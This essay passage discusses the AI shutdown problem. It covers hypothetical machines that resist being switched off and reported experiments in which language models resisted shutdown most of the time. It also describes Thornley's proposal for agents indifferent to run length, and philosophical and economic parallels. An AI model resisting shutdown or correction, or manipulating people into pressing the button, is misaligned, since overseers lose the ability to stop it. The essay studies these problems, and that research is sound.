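Soares and colleagues describe a machine that learns from people and still resists them. Its goal is to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction, and its programmers assume they can always stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine works out which drugs satisfy people most. It then has a reason to resist anyone who wants to turn it off, since that would end the supply. It could learn a lot about what satisfies people, but its programmers were wrong to make satisfaction the goal. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about machines that are uncertain which moral values are right. Such machines would still resist a change to the framework they use to handle that uncertainty.

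Thorstad replies that a machine that doesn't always do what we want is still far from one that continues towards catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorem as a prediction. It matters less to a designer, who wants to know that the machine will stop even when it is sure the warning is mistaken.

The experiments so far are hard to interpret. In one that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. With an instruction in the prompt to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

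Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown altogether if the instructions also explained how to comply. The models had been told to finish a task, so some may have been confused about which instruction took priority. Continuing would not have caused serious harm in any of these tests.

### No preference about how long to run

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. Suppose you can't decide between a job as a teacher and one as a carpenter, and then the school offers another £50 a year. If you had been exactly indifferent, you would now choose teaching, so if you are still undecided, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

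In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have such a gap between any two runs of different lengths. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 in a short run, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also relies on incomplete preferences, in a model where a person sends the machine a shutdown instruction along with their preferences.

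Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent of this kind compares its options by ignoring how likely each length is. If *u*(*X* | *l*) is the value of option *X* given that the run has length *l*, the agent chooses the option with the highest

Σ *u*(*X* | *l*),

added up over the possible lengths. The rule applies when the options leave the same lengths possible. Suppose, then, that a machine can pay 1 to reduce the chance of shutdown from 50% to 1%. An ordinary maximizer would pay, because 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9 is more than 5. Thornley's agent adds the values for the long and short runs without their probabilities, which gives 10 + 0 = 10 for leaving the button alone and 9 − 1 = 8 for interfering. It leaves the button alone, much as someone who was sure they couldn't affect when they would die might spend nothing on trying.

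By the same calculation, the agent wouldn't spend resources to repair a faulty shutdown button, since a repair also changes only how likely each length is. Unless its designers gave it another reason to make repairs, it would be shutdownable but not fully corrigible.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to more advanced agents and to grids the agents had not seen in training. In a typical grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4.

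The agent plays the same grid many times, and its reward is smaller whenever it picks a length that already has more than its share of the earlier picks. In Cullen and colleagues' setting, an agent that repeats its first choice on the second run gets about 95% of the normal reward, and one that switches gets about 105%. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by picking a length at random and then collecting the most valuable coins it can.

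Cullen and colleagues measured usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. When there are two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. On the new grids, two kinds of trained agent scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. An agent that chose one length 77% of the time would score about 0.78 for neutrality. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

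A LessWrong post on the same work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, also reports a test in which four language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. The training made all four choose to pay less often. These results show that models can learn the unusual pattern of choices, though answering a question about coins is very different from working independently for months.

Thorstad objects that an agent with this pattern collects less. In the typical grid, an ordinary agent always delays shutdown and collects 4, while a neutral one averages 3. If the second coin were worth 400, the ordinary agent would collect 400 and the neutral one would average 201. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. Thorstad compares this to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he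 doesn't pay his taxes, but forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that average coins collected would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness. But an agent that scored well on that measure would prefer longer runs, and they want to avoid that preference because it could lead an agent to resist shutdown. How much it matters that they depart from the everyday meaning depends on why the run might end. Owners want a machine to ignore the chance that they will press the shutdown button, but they may well want it to fill in a form that would get it another month of work.

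In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson take nearly the opposite approach, proposing machines whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a machine would do its work in order to be shut down. The proposal gives up the requirement that the machine not seek shutdown, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can deal with the risk that it will manipulate people into pressing the button.

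### Obedience, ropes and willing servants

Moral philosophers had written a great deal about deference before 2014. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that one person has legitimate authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying that person's instructions than by relying on their own judgement. The instructions then replace that judgement. A hiker who trusts a mountain guide leaves the path when the guide tells her to, without weighing the instruction against how safe the path looks.

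A machine that treated "stop" this way would meet Thornley's first condition. But a machine with a mistaken goal may be confident that it knows better than its programmers, and if so it would misapply Raz's test and conclude that it needn't obey. Raz was also writing about instructions already given. A soldier who obeys every order can still hope to avoid guard duty, and may stay away when the sergeant is choosing. Philosophers could call this dishonest, but Raz's theory doesn't describe what the soldier would have to want to avoid being tempted.

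Raz did describe the kind of preference that Thornley's proposal requires. In the same book, he called two options incommensurable if neither is better and some third option is better than one of them but not the other. The school's extra £50 fits this definition. Raz used the idea to discuss careers and friendships, not obedience.

Ethicists have also discussed Ulysses contracts, named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. A patient with bipolar disorder may agree, while well, that doctors should treat her during her next episode even if she refuses. The ethical question is whether they may then hold her to that agreement, which is another case of value change. But Soares and colleagues hoped to avoid an agent that, like Ulysses at the mast, wants to resist and can't.

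The literature on willing servants comes closer, because it includes agents whose wants someone has designed. In 1973 Thomas Hill described a wife who gladly defers to her husband in everything, and argued that her deference can still be objectionable, because she may not appreciate her own moral rights. In 2007 Steve Petersen argued that it could be permissible to build robots that want to do our laundry. Both asked whether such an arrangement is acceptable. Wanting to serve doesn't solve the shutdown problem, because a robot that loves doing laundry has a reason to stop its owner from switching it off before the laundry is done.

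Plato's Socrates, a much older example, meets all three of Thornley's conditions. In the *Crito*, he is in prison awaiting execution and refuses to let his friends help him escape. In the *Phaedo*, he says that a philosopher should be ready to die but shouldn't kill himself before a god makes it necessary. He keeps arguing about the soul until the poison arrives, and then he drinks it. Plato had therefore imagined an agent that neither prevents nor causes its own end and works competently in the meantime.

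Socrates behaves this way because he believes that escape would be unjust and that people belong to the gods. To copy him, a designer would have to give a machine similar convictions and make sure they held under temptation. Thornley doubts this approach because nobody can yet check whether a trained aversion is general or strong enough. Plato wanted to know whether Socrates was right and didn't look for other sets of preferences that would lead to the same behaviour.

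The best match for utility indifference is the golden parachute, a large payment that a company promises its managers if they lose their jobs in a takeover. Economists studied these payments in the 1980s. Without one, a manager may fight a bid that would benefit the shareholders. If the payment is too large, he may invite a bad bid. The company wants an amount that makes him neither resist his replacement nor seek it, which is the problem of choosing *s* between 8 and 12. A perfectly compensated manager also has no financial reason to keep the dismissal procedure working, although, unlike the machine, he may care about the company anyway.

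Raz and others who wrote about Ulysses contracts and servants asked whether someone should defer, or whether others may make them defer. The shutdown problem is to find preferences that would make an agent neither resist correction nor seek it. No moral philosopher seems to have pursued that goal before 2014, though a single overlooked article could show otherwise. Economists had pursued a very similar goal for managers whose other motives they couldn't choose.

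### Whether a design question belongs to ethics

One can object that this proves very little, since the shutdown problem is new to ethics only because it isn't part of ethics. Moral philosophers had also never asked how to build a suspension bridge, and that isn't considered a gap in ethics. Thornley himself says the shutdown problem is mostly engineering. Soares and Fallenstein call corrigibility a "technical problem" and the question of what to do when one is unsure what is right a "philosophical problem".

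The comparison with bridges is a little unfair, because moral philosophers have long asked what people should be disposed to want. Aristotle discussed how to train the young to take pleasure in the right things, and Railton's argument about the demon concerns which habits of thought a good person should acquire. A question about an agent's preferences doesn't fall outside ethics just because someone intends to build the agent.

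Still, the objection is right about the new part of the problem. Once someone has decided that the agent should stop on command and not interfere with the button, finding preferences that produce this behaviour is a matter of proof and experiment. Thornley's theorems belong to decision theory rather than ethics, since they would be just as true if a tyrant controlled the button.

The ethical questions arise when designers decide what behaviour to ask for. They have to settle who may press the shutdown button, whether a machine should stop during a rescue, and whether it should ever refuse because the person pressing the button is plainly in the wrong. People have asked the same things about soldiers and civil servants for centuries. If a machine could have interests, its designers would also have to ask whether they wrong it by making it unable to mind its own end. Hill's essay on the contented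 wife would be a sensible place to start.
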